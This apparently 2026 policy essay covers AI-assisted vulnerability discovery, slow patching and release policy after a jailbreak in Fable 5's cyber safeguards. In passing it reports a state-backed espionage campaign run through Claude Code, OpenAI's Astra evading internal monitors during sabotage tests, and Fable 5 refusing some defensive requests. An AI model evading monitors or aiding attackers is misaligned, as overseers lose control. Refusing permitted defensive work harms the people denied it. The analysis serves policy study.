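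The model assumes that attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities independently of each other, that programmers add no new ones, and that each unit of effort uncovers the same number. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, reasonable changes to these assumptions don't change the basic pattern.

The model also excludes a vulnerability once defenders find it, but in practice an attacker can use it until someone repairs it. If defenders repair only a share *f* of what they find, the attacker still has *A* × (1 − *fD*/*N*) usable vulnerabilities. The table applies this extension to the same program.

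| Vulnerabilities each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair half | Defenders repair one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 79.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 87.5 |

If defenders repair half or less of the vulnerabilities they find, more thorough searching by both sides never reduces the number that attackers can exploit. A model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities therefore favours defenders only if they repair enough of what they find.

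### The older dispute over finding vulnerabilities

Long before AI could help find vulnerabilities, security experts were arguing about whether defenders should search for them at all. Rescorla pointed out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) that a published fix also reveals the vulnerability to attackers. Many users take months to install the fix, and attackers can break into their computers in the meantime. If the finder had kept quiet, perhaps nobody else would ever have found the vulnerability.

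He turned this into a simple test. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker would find the same vulnerability independently, *C*<sub>priv</sub> the damage that attackers would do before anyone else knew about it, and *C*<sub>pub</sub> the damage they do after the announcement. Reporting the vulnerability reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

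If secret attacks would do 1 unit of damage and attacks after the announcement do 4, *p* has to be above 80%.

Rescorla doubted that *p* was anywhere near that high. If researchers were using up a program's supply of vulnerabilities, they should find fewer as the program aged. He found no clear decline in any of the four operating systems he studied, which included Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. This suggested that the supply was huge, in which case two people are unlikely to find the same vulnerability. But his data were too noisy to rule out a decline. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) predicted a decline for the operating system OpenBSD, though Ozment's later work with more data found that it started later and was slower than predicted.

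In 2017, two groups measured how often different people find the same vulnerability. One group, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied a private collection of exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of someone else finding a given vulnerability was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

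Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate among more than 2,600 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Of these, 12.7% had each been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates produced by Google's automated testing.

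The two studies measured different things. RAND started from a secret collection of vulnerabilities, while Herr and colleagues used reports about popular software, including some software that companies pay outsiders to examine. The results also depend on the period measured, as Ablon notes in the slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). Over the whole life of the RAND collection, 40% of the vulnerabilities became public. Still, none of these figures is close to the 80% in the example. When people did the searching, most of the vulnerabilities a defender found were probably not ones an attacker was about to use.

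Two copies of one AI model might well search the same parts of a program, so they may find more of the same vulnerabilities than two researchers whose different habits lead them to different parts. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools could lead to more overlap in what attackers and defenders find, and showed that this would favour defenders, who would then be removing the same vulnerabilities that attackers were going to find.

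There are some early signs that different defenders find the same vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 vulnerabilities that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, the security company where he works, also describes a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the startup AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Because this overlap is between defenders, it is only indirect evidence about attackers.

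Overlap helps defenders only after they have repaired the vulnerability. Until then, an attacker with a similar model is fairly likely to find any given vulnerability that Anthropic found with Mythos. AI also affects both sides of Rescorla's test. It raises *p*, which is a reason to report vulnerabilities, but it also raises *C*<sub>pub</sub> by helping attackers turn published repairs into exploits, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Installing repairs faster would reduce *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

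### Found, confirmed and patched in 2026

Anthropic reported that by May 22, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, it and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The company had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found another 6,202 serious vulnerabilities, by Mythos Preview's estimate. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as both real and serious.

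The software's maintainers rate the findings as less severe than Claude does. In Garrity's comparison of findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Repairs have lagged far behind. The table compares two snapshots of Anthropic's public dashboard for open-source software. The first is preserved in a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026), and the second comes from Anthropic (2026).

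| Date | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of vulnerabilities patched doubled, but the backlog almost tripled. The patched share of one in eight matches the worst case in the earlier table, where the attacker gains more usable vulnerabilities as searching increases. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce, and because maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest reports.

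Critics use a much lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) presents the 217 as all the fixes the project had produced in seven months. That can't be the total for Mythos because, according to Anthropic, Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

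The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which has not always matched its dashboard. In September, Garrity found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. The 37,966 is also a poor basis for a percentage because it seems to include what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, meaning every crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it.

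Anthropic is to blame for some of this confusion. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that the company would not release details. Researchers normally keep a new vulnerability confidential for up to 90 days so that users can protect themselves. This practice excuses much of the secrecy in June, but it doesn't excuse having two official counts, one twice as large as the other.

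The project has kept finding more vulnerabilities. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000. That count presumably includes vulnerabilities in the partners' own software, since it is far above the open-source figures.

### Why the backlog grows

Someone has to confirm that each vulnerability is real, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else and publish it. In open-source projects, that person is often a volunteer. Anthropic says that serious vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly.

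False alarms take up the same people's time. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. They had also been dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says they were faster mainly because they own the code, so they did not have to go through volunteers or coordinate disclosure with anyone.

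That result partly supports Katie Moussouris, who wants AI repair to be widely available. But the tool was then running Claude Opus 4.7, which is weaker than Fable 5 and was already on general sale. Defenders with many ordinary vulnerabilities to fix may therefore get much of the benefit without a model as strong as Fable 5. A stronger model would help them more if it also wrote and tested repairs that maintainers could trust. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, expects AI to take on more of this work (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026).

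### From disclosure to attack

A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag in security, cites Ablon and Bogart's estimate that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. Just Security says that Mythos could do it within minutes or hours, but that describes what the model may be capable of, not the average delay before real attacks.

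Even at the 2017 speed, an organisation that took two months to install a patch was exposed for weeks. If attackers need only hours, nearly everyone is exposed for a while. A defender then gains more from installing patches a week sooner than from finding another hundred vulnerabilities.

However, attackers have never used most of the vulnerabilities available to them, so thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities need not lead to thousands of attacks. Just Security puts the share exploited historically at 5–6%. VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them, or about 0.5%. That share may rise, because many of the entries are recent and some attacks go unnoticed.

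The share is low partly because writing a reliable exploit takes an expert a lot of time. If AI does that work cheaply, attackers may exploit vulnerabilities they used to ignore. They may also choose different victims. Meserole expects them to target small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled attackers may not have considered worth the effort.

Arthur Tellis argued in June that the vast majority of hacking operations don't use zero-days, and that monitoring and keeping systems separate can limit the damage from those that do. Attackers can steal a password or trick an employee instead. AI can help defenders against these attacks too, for example by sorting through the security alerts that overwhelm small teams.

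### Attacks that used AI

Attackers have been using AI for some time. Five days before Fable 5's launch, Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents throughout their operations, from studying a target to extracting its data. Criminals with little skill were profitably making and selling AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

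Just Security describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The AI worked largely by itself, but the hacking tools were fairly basic and only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

Most of this evidence is about models in general. Someone who writes ransomware with AI may have used an open-weight model with no working safeguards, or asked for ordinary code that no safeguard was meant to block. Fixing a jailbreak in Fable 5 would not have stopped either. Schneier on Security explains that OpenAI had deliberately turned off safety filters for its models when they broke into Hugging Face. That attack therefore did not depend on a flaw in the safeguards.

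The espionage campaign is more relevant because the hackers used a product that Anthropic controlled, and its safeguards did not stop them in time. But the campaign involved an earlier model with a smaller safety margin than Fable 5's. Anthropic also discovered and exposed the campaign, which would have been much harder if the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers. None of these accounts mentions the technique from Amazon's report.

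The evidence of benefits is similarly limited, because Glasswing's results come from selected defenders using Mythos, a model without cybersecurity safeguards. The results show that Mythos is useful for defence, but they don't measure how much the public gains from Fable 5, which refused some defensive requests in June. Subtracting the figures for attackers from those for defenders therefore wouldn't by itself show whether Fable 5 should have stayed on sale.

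### Verified software and the long run

Some people expect defenders to win eventually because AI will write software without vulnerabilities. They hope AI will do this through formal verification, in which programmers state precisely what a program must do and a computer checks a mathematical proof that it does. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this would be equivalent to defenders finding every vulnerability before the program reaches its users.

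A pseudonymous commentator, Teortaxes, argued in June that Fable or a successor could write unbreakable software, and that the main obstacle was the cost of labour. Others in the discussion noted that people had already written cryptographic software that they could not break, even with far more effort than it took to write. One compared security to chess, where stronger players draw more often, and said that in security a draw counts as a win for the defender.

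Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that defenders would come out ahead if everyone had the same superhuman hacking tool. An attacker can concentrate on one target, while defenders have to protect all of them, and most software will not be of superhuman quality for a while. He accepted that proofs are possible for simple, well-defined tasks, but thought they would be very hard for whole systems and would make programs less efficient. They also do not prevent fraud and impersonation. He also drew a different lesson from chess, where programs kept improving past the level he had thought might be perfect play.

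Schneier on Security raises the related problem that newer models will attack software written by older ones. No future model can refute a valid proof about the software, but the proof covers only what the programmers thought to specify. A bank could prove that its payment program follows every rule and still lose money when a caller persuades an employee to approve a transfer.

The two sides may be right about different software. An encryption library does a few well-defined things, and its maintainers could plausibly verify all of it. A hospital runs old programs from dozens of suppliers, some of which no longer exist, and nobody is likely to rewrite those programs soon. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the advantage would shift decisively to defenders only if defenders found a large majority of the vulnerabilities in their systems, and found them faster than programmers added new ones. AI could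 make it harder to keep up with new vulnerabilities. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a prediction that AI will produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend", though it may also help people design safer ones.

Anthropic is optimistic about the long run too, but warns of a dangerous period in which people find vulnerabilities quickly and patch them slowly. An eventual advantage for defenders is therefore a weak reason to tolerate a dangerous flaw now. It may even be a reason to restrict hacking abilities for longer, if defenders use the time to rewrite their software.

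### Why biology differs

Fable 5's classifiers also block dangerous requests about biology. Biological knowledge is dual-use too, because understanding how a disease spreads helps both people who want to stop it and people who want to cause an outbreak. Biology differs mostly in how fast a defence can spread.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) sets out factors that Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe use to judge whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more. These include whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway and how hard it is to distribute a solution. For software, publication often helps defenders more, because a maintainer can write one fix and copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost.

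A vaccine is much harder to distribute than a software patch. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised its first vaccine against it that December. This was very fast for a vaccine but far slower than two weeks for a software patch, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. For some biological agents, there may be no vaccine or cure to distribute.

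A better model may not help defenders enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. It describes biotechnology as particularly favourable to attackers. In hacking, by contrast, a defender with the stronger model can look for the vulnerabilities a weaker model would find, and repair them first. Just Security therefore considers schemes such as Glasswing unusually well suited to hacking and thinks other dangers may need different responses.

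Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, but a further difficulty seems to follow from their reasoning. Defenders gain from more investment once they can cover nearly every route of attack. A program has a finite number of vulnerabilities, while the number of possible harmful agents is effectively unlimited. Some defences, such as better ventilation, protective masks and early detection of outbreaks, work against many agents at once. But they take years to build, and people can mostly build them without knowing how to make any particular weapon, so releasing that knowledge does little to speed them up.

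These arguments are theoretical, and neither 2023 paper measures how much a current model would help attackers or defenders. A software exploit can do damage as soon as someone runs it, but a person with instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. How much a jailbreak would help that person depends on how many of these needs the model helps with.

If a jailbreak gave serious help with a biological weapon and Anthropic could not close it, the case for keeping the model on sale would be much weaker than it was for "fix this code". With "fix this code", Moussouris could argue that defenders needed the blocked behaviour every day. Few people need detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous, and there would be no equivalent of a software patch to protect everyone else while the model stayed available. The harm could be so large that even a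 small chance of a successful attack might outweigh a lot of everyday usefulness.

But a developer is also less likely to face that choice in biology. Most customers would not notice if a hosted model refused every request close to weapons work, whereas refusing to find vulnerabilities interferes with ordinary programming. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards fits this pattern, since it mostly helped people with everyday questions. Broad refusals would mainly burden vaccine developers and other life scientists, who would need some form of vetted access.

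The developer of an open-weight model can't add such a refusal after release, and people at risk from a biological attack have no equivalent of a software update. A serious flaw in the model's biological safeguards is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold the weights than a comparable flaw in its cybersecurity safeguards.

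## What company policies and laws say about release

In the United States, the company that builds a model normally decides whether to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for making that decision. All three policies require safeguards that the company itself judges to be good enough, not flawless.

### What a company has to show before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies most directly to a model like Fable 5 because it covers hacking. Its purpose is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "High" if, for example, the model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates the ability "Critical" if the model can find zero-days in many well-defended critical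 systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also requires these safeguards during development.

OpenAI can argue in several ways that attackers won't do such harm. The model may refuse dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks, monitoring may catch attackers before the damage reaches an unacceptable scale, or OpenAI may give access only to users it trusts. A model with a known jailbreak can therefore still pass if monitoring or vetting makes up for the model's failures to refuse.

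OpenAI applied this standard to Astra, which it rated Critical in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026). In tests, Astra had built a chain of exploits that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a web page. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged this sufficient when combined with classifiers, monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

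OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI thus knowingly released its most dangerous model with unfixed weaknesses, as its own policy allowed.

*Path to Astra* also set out the safeguards that a Critical model needs. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had such a model. In August the company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer. But it published the requirements in the same post that announced Astra met them, so outsiders could not object to the standard before OpenAI applied it.

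*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is too vague about the level of assurance to be much of a commitment. When OpenAI later announced its decision on Astra, it gave the refusal rate but not the lowest rate it would have accepted.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has no threshold for hacking. Its table of dangerous capabilities covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and the automation of research. The abilities that led to the June order therefore trigger no specific requirement in the company's main safety policy.

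For known types of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Part of the argument is that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A jailbreak that works reliably and remains unblocked would probably defeat this argument, but one that works only occasionally, or that the developer quickly blocks, might not. The lack of a fix matters here only because the flaw gives access to something catastrophic.

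Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. It commits more firmly to disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, identifies levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. When a model reaches one of these levels in an area open to misuse, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risks have been "minimised to an acceptable level" (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

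### When a flaw appears after release

OpenAI's framework requires the company to act if it gets reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected. It must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient, but it does not have to withdraw a model when someone finds a flaw. Under this rule, a report like Amazon's would have led to a review, and the outcome would have depended on what the flaw exposed and what the other safeguards still blocked.

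Anthropic (2026) preserves a non-binding plan from October 2024 for how the company would respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic would start work on a patch and, if it could not apply one immediately, change the model's instructions to reinforce its safety constraints. Human reviewers would handle the difficult cases. The plan is written on the assumption that a patch will eventually come, and it includes no guidance on a flaw that Anthropic could fix only by taking away something defenders need.

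Anthropic's current policy requires it to track and report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, usually in the next Risk Report, and to try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. The reports help outsiders hold Anthropic to account later, but they can come up to six months apart, so they are little use in an emergency.

Anthropic added a faster procedure when Fable 5 returned. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also said a team would monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It did not say which measures it would take, or whether they could include switching the model off.

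### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. Outside review of a Risk Report is required only in limited cases, such as when the trust asks for it.

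OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation or decide without the group, and a board committee oversees these decisions. It is unclear how many specialists still support this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

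An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, makes a similar complaint about Google's framework. It considers the April update an improvement but calls the new governance section thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

At all three companies, their own employees decide whether a flaw is tolerable. But Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

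### What happens when a rival releases first

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a clause that lets the company lower its requirements because of a rival. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if it meets three conditions:

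- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, and the clause apparently still stands. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI promised to develop the framework further in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It released Astra under the existing framework the next month, and did not cite the clause in its published case for the model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices on September 28.

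Open-weight models make the last condition easy to meet because users can remove their refusals, so almost any hosted model with working safeguards is more protective. The first condition is the main limit, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition, and small permitted increases in risk can add up.

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's model could therefore make a flaw in an OpenAI model look more tolerable, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had relaxed anything.

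Until Anthropic changed its position in February 2026, its commitments about its own models did not depend on what others did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

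In the new version, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, though the argument could still be correct.

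Anthropic may now release models partly because they add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose, even if the total danger is high. If it does, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how far the comparison influenced the decision, what good the release would do, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. OpenAI's clause does not require such approval, but Anthropic's policy does not require the company to stay safer than the rival it cites.

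Other commitments can require more caution from Anthropic, depending on its rivals. If it is clearly ahead with what the policy calls a highly capable model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary.

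"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research, so a model that is excellent only at hacking doesn't qualify. The commitments also don't cover a common case, where competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to.

According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. The February 2025 version of its framework went further by warning that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it set no conditions as specific as OpenAI's.

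### The executive order and export law

On June 2, a week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up a clearinghouse through which federal agencies share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, as well as a testing process that was to start on July 31.

An executive order directs federal agencies. It can't by itself force a private company to withhold a product, because that power must come from Congress. Developers have cooperated anyway. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration when it delayed Astra in August (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

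The government used export law to stop Fable 5, the first time it had restricted an AI model this way, according to CNAS. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Export law is useful in an emergency because a letter like the one Anthropic received takes effect at once.

However, it is doubtful that using Fable 5 counts as an export. Anthropic hosts the model and sends customers only its answers. In advisory opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department has treated computing provided over the internet as a service, not as an export of the software or machines used to provide it. If that reasoning covers AI models, a foreign customer who types "fix this code" has not received a controlled item.

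The government could point out that the same Act lets the department control Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services, even when those Americans export nothing. That power fits the reason Howard Lutnick gave for the order, but it is a much weaker basis for cutting off every foreign national, including users in allied countries and Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic might also have argued that the order restricted speech. Some federal appeals judges treated source code as protected expression in encryption export cases around 2000, but a commercial service that writes code on request is different from source code itself. The Act also exempts export decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so a company would probably have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The controls lasted eighteen days, which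 was too short for a court to settle these questions.

Even if the order was lawful, export law is poorly suited to flaws in safeguards. It restricts access by nationality and destination, so under the June letter an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. The law also gave officials no procedure for testing the flaw or weighing it against the model's benefits.

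### The EU's rules and the bills in Congress

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which lists large-scale cyberattacks among these risks.

A company that signs the code's chapter on safety must define in advance what level of risk it will accept, with a margin for error. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they later become unacceptable, it must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Like the companies' own policies, the code requires safeguards to be adequate rather than perfect, and the developer is the first to judge whether they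 are adequate.

The Act, unlike the companies' policies, lets a public authority overrule that judgement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU, and to fine a developer that does not comply.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty, but the company writes the framework itself, and the law gives the state no power to block a release.

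Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stricter state laws in place. They differ in what else they demand:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
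- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended.

Any of these would give officials a clearer basis for stopping a release than export law did in June. The regulator would still have to decide which flaws make a model dangerous.

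| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2 | In force | None by itself |
| US export controls | Law in force; order against Fable 5 withdrawn June 30 | Can bar foreign users, with doubts about hosted models |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| EU code of practice | In effect, but voluntary | Signatories promise to withhold a model with unacceptable risks |
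| California's transparency law | In force | None |
| MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | Would let a federal regulator block dangerous models |

### Procedures proposed since June

When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic made several commitments to the US government. It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff will work alongside the government's testers. When it identifies a significant jailbreak, it will investigate quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards so that the government can test them independently. It will also take part in the clearinghouse that the June order created, and set aside computing power for government research.

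These commitments are voluntary and give the government no veto. Anthropic says it wants strong regulation to make such rules binding on all frontier developers equally.

These measures would not necessarily have prevented the June dispute. According to a person close to the company, the government had already helped test Fable 5 before the launch. The promise to notify officials covers only "significant" jailbreaks, and Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor, so officials could again have heard about it first from someone else and been just as alarmed.

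CNAS proposed a procedure that gives the government more of the work. CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders of AI models had the upper hand. The same two agencies would run a permanent process for reported jailbreaks:

1. Receive the report in one central place.
2. Reproduce the jailbreak and variants of it.
3. Test whether it works on other companies' models.
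4. Assess how severe it is.
5. Share the findings across the government.
6. Authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the danger.

The response would depend on the severity and need not involve the model. If a jailbreak let more people carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, the government could help the likely targets strengthen their defences. This is especially useful when nobody can fix the flaw, because it reduces the harm without repairing or withdrawing the model.

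In June, this process would have replaced verbal warnings with a test that both sides could discuss. Testing other models early would also have shown whether Fable 5 was unusual. But CNAS sets no deadlines, so a slow investigation could leave a dangerous model on sale or keep a harmless one off the market. CNAS also doesn't describe how a company could appeal the result, and it leaves unclear whether independent researchers would need the agencies' permission to publish their findings.

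### How product liability law treats dangers that cannot be removed

Courts have long dealt with products that are both useful and dangerous. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many US courts follow, generally calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A saw without a blade guard may be defective if a guard would have prevented injuries at little cost, but a saw is not defective just because it can cut people, since it must be able to cut to be useful.

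The Institute's earlier Restatement had a category for "unavoidably unsafe" products. Its example was the rabies vaccine, which could then cause serious injury but protected people from a terrible death. A manufacturer that prepared the vaccine properly and warned of the danger was not liable just because the danger remained.

By analogy, someone suing over "fix this code" would argue that the July classifier was a safer design that Anthropic should have used from the start. Anthropic could answer that the classifier obstructed ordinary programming and prevented little harm. A court would consider both arguments, because a redesign that ruins the product is not a reasonable alternative. Katie Moussouris's claim that any fix would weaken the model for defenders would therefore help Anthropic. In this area of law, the lack of an acceptable fix is usually a reason to find that a product is not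 defective.

There are exceptions for products whose danger far outweighs their usefulness. The 1998 Restatement discusses an exploding cigar, which a court might find defective even though no safer design would still explode. For prescription drugs, the test is whether a well-informed doctor would prescribe the drug to any group of patients. A drug that is right for some patients and dangerous for others can stay on the market, with doctors controlling who gets it. Under restricted release, the people who vet a model's users have a similar role.

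The comparison has limits. A warning lets a patient decide whether to accept a vaccine's risks, but a warning to Fable 5's customers doesn't protect a hospital that one of them attacks. Courts are also often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a criminal's deliberate act. They haven't settled whether a chatbot is legally a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the company Character.AI go ahead. And a court in a liability case can normally examine harm that has already happened, while whoever decides on a release has to estimate it in advance.

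## Weighing harm against benefit in a release decision

A developer that has to decide before any harm has happened can at least write down what it is comparing. Let *G* be the general benefit of releasing a model, such as the time it saves programmers, and *D* what defenders gain from it. Let *A* be the extra harm from misuse, and *m* the share of that harm that safeguards other than the flawed one stop, for instance by catching attackers through monitoring. All of these are differences from a world without the release, so *G*, *D* and *A* shrink if a rival would supply the same abilities anyway. Releasing the model is worthwhile if

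*G* + *D* > *A*(1 − *m*)

Fixing the flaw is a separate decision. A fix is worth making if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

### Three cases

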